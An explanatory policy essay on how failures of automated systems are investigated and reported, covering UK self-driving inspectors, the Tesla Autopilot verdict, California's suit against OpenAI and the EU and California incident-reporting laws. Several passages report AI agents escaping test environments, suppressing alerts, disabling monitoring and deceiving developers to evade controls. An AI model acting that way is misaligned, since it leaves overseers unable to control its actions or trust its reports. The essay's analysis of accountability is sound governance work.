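Britain has since legislated for something similar on its roads. Under section 61 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the inspectors' purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of self-driving vehicles, and "it is no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". In late 2025 the government was still working out the detailed regulations. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes inspectors who can enter premises and compel people to hand over evidence, though only as a last resort. They can investigate near misses and vehicles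 that nobody thinks were at fault. Their recommendations will not be binding.

A separate regulator will decide on penalties, and a "data-sharing firewall" will stop it from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. If an engineer tells an inspector that their team cut a test short to meet a deadline, the regulator will have to find that out for itself. The department had not decided when courts could use the inspectors' evidence, and it asked for ideas on how to obtain evidence held abroad.

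A larger gap is that the remit covers an incident only if an authorised self-driving vehicle was on the road. A prototype like Uber's would probably not qualify, and neither would a Tesla on Autopilot, because each needs a driver to supervise it. The inspectors would therefore miss many of the crashes in which the person supervising is most likely to be blamed.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body gives witnesses stronger protection. The Health and Care Act 2022 generally forbids it from disclosing material it gathers during an investigation, with exceptions such as a serious and continuing risk to patients. A court can obtain the material only if the High Court orders its disclosure after weighing the interests of justice against the likely harm to future investigations. A radiologist could admit to reading some scans in 90 seconds without expecting the interview notes to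 reach the hospital's lawyers. The protection does not cover the hospital's own records, which lawyers can still request.

The body works at a national level, so a single missed bleed might never reach it. The government also planned to move it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England and can prosecute providers. The Department for Transport expects the purpose of the investigations to stay the same, but staff may speak less freely to investigators whose organisation can also prosecute.

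### Companies and the evaluators they invite

A company investigating itself has the best access to the evidence but also the strongest reason to stop early. It can mislead readers by leaving things out, without writing anything false. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack did not explain who resumed the tests or why. Anthropic did describe how its vetting of training tasks was overloaded. Companies therefore sometimes publish organisational causes, but readers depend on what the company chooses to explain.

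Records can also be missing because nobody kept them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that investigators need the organisational context of an incident as well as the system's logs. They want companies to preserve records of changes to safeguards, the assumptions behind risk assessments, and who could approve or escalate a decision. In the scan case, that would include a dated record of the staffing cut and of the accuracy figures management relied on in making it.

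The team also compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. About half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, and four clearly described a way for employees to escalate concerns or report wrongdoing. Companies may do more than they publish, but an outsider can't assume the records exist.

An outside evaluator adds independence only within the terms of its access. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, did not cover the company's safeguards, and the law firm and engineers that Cruise hired worked within similar limits. An evaluator may accept narrow terms because refusing could mean getting no access, or because it hopes to be invited back. The important terms cover who sets the questions, which staff the evaluator can interview, whether the company can delete passages before publication, and what happens if the evaluator finds something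 outside the agreed scope.

Evaluators have little legal protection if they come into conflict with a company. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, does not protect them from retaliation for making reports or helping government investigators. A company could respond to either by declining to work with them again.

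Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that on the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced four outside evaluators to monitor its systems during testing before release. To explain an accident afterwards, they would also need the company's internal records.

### A jury divides the fault

A court can compel evidence, but its job is to decide who is liable. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

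Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Carscoops quotes the company's claim that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% to blame in August 2025. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the victims, according to CBT News.

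The 33% measures fault rather than causal influence, so it doesn't provide the ranking that an AcciMap lacks. If an attentive driver would have prevented the crash, and so would a car that refused to continue without one, then both failures were necessary for the crash, but a jury still has to divide 100% of the fault between them. The jury also divided fault only between the driver and the manufacturer, so the regulators who allowed the system on the road received no share. The verdict contains no recommendations, so Tesla has to work out for itself what to change.

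The case shows both the value and the limits of the power to compel evidence. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' side did not exist. A safety investigator without the power to compel evidence, or a determined opponent of Tesla to help, might have accepted the company's answer.

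But litigation is slow, and the verdict came more than six years after the crash. A judge upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. In a brief listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), business groups also opposed a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Safety investigators often recommend such features because the standard ones did not prevent the accident.

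### California's case against OpenAI

In August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to it (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

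The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames management rather than the overseer. It alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, and that the company told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

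These are a prosecutor's claims, which no court has yet tested, and "culture" is a particularly hard cause to prove. To show how it contributed, California would need more specific evidence, such as a launch date that led someone to restart the evaluations on 7 July. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the case continues, lawyers can ask a judge to order the company to produce more and can question managers under oath, but the public may never see the answers if the case settles.

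OpenAI also objects that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count them differently. California also demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, which could cost much more.

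### What the reporting laws require

Laws that require companies to report incidents could give investigators evidence without a lawsuit. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
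|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model, or after a developer loses control of one; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
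| Causes | "What went wrong with the system?" and the likely cause, with root causes left to a final report | Not among the required contents |
| Near misses | No | Only the deception clause covers events before any harm |

Neither law specifically requires a company to report organisational causes. A European company could describe a staffing cut when asked for the likely cause, but it is also asked what went wrong "with the system", which points it towards the software. In California, the text published by Counsel Stack requires the reporting mechanism to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could give "an agent left its test environment" as the description and meet these requirements without mentioning who had let the test continue.

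It isn't clear that SB 53 covers the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died or was injured, and the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The deception clause might apply, but only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about each condition for months, but the deadline for reporting is 15 days.

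The near-miss gap matters more for overseers. If the delay in the scan case seriously harmed the patient, Article 73 could require a report about the radiologist who missed a bleed, but not about the radiologists who caught one. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a reporting scheme that relied on software alerts would miss many incidents.

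Their own proposed form has a required section on suspected contributing factors, with boxes for "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps". These would prompt a reporter to consider management, as the upper rows of an AcciMap do. But the reporter may work for those managers and can leave both boxes empty.

The European rules may not produce many reports soon. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the rules on high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports in that state, which may not be open to the public. From 2027 it must report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

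### The price of candour

A company takes a greater legal risk by publishing a managerial cause than a technical one. A software fault can look like an honest mistake, but a decision to release software despite a warning suggests that managers knew of the danger. In the Florida case, Tesla argued against punitive damages by denying "reckless disregard for human life". A memo showing that managers accepted a known risk would be useful evidence of such disregard, and it is also what a CAST analyst hopes to find.

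In a hypothetical case, a patient sues the supplier of the scan software for £10 million. The supplier expects a 20% chance of losing if it reports only a faulty update, and a 50% chance if it also reports that managers released the update early to meet a sales deadline. The supplier therefore has an incentive to omit the deadline, because mentioning it raises the expected cost from £2 million to £5 million, while most of the benefit goes to patients of other suppliers that learn from the mistake.

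Silence is also risky, because the patient's lawyers may discover the deadline anyway. Suppose that if they do, the chance of losing rises to the same 50%, and a court that finds against the supplier adds £5 million for the concealment. Silence then costs an average of £7.5 million if the lawyers discover the deadline and £2 million if they don't. Candour is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above about 55%. Investigators who can compel evidence make discovery more likely, so they can encourage voluntary disclosure.

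An organization saves the most money by blaming the human overseer when that person does not work for it. Tesla would have owed nothing if the jury had accepted that its customer was entirely at fault. The scan supplier would gain in the same way by blaming the radiologist. The hospital would gain less, since an employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, but it might still prefer blaming one radiologist to having a public argument about staffing.

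Disclosure has already had consequences for AI companies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's suit cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The suit also cites OpenAI's published research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less. Four civil-society groups have also sued five AI companies over reported incidents, in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026). One of the defendants is Anthropic, which had searched its own records and published what it found.

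Existing protections are patchy. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154, nobody can use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns. Neither law protects an AI company that publishes a frank account of its own management.

Extending such protection to companies' own reports would have a drawback for victims. If a supplier could make a damaging memo unusable in court by including it in a safety report, an injured patient might lose the best evidence of negligence. A narrower rule would protect statements made for the safety investigation but leave the original memo available to lawyers.

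Britain's plan for self-driving vehicles comes close to this, because the safety inspectors and the regulator are each expected to collect their own evidence. The plan also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they require, and senior managers who agreed to it can go to prison. Managers would have a personal reason to release the records, and staff could explain them to an inspector who is not trying to build a case. However, the same witnesses may have to give two interviews, and they will probably be more careful in the one with the regulator.
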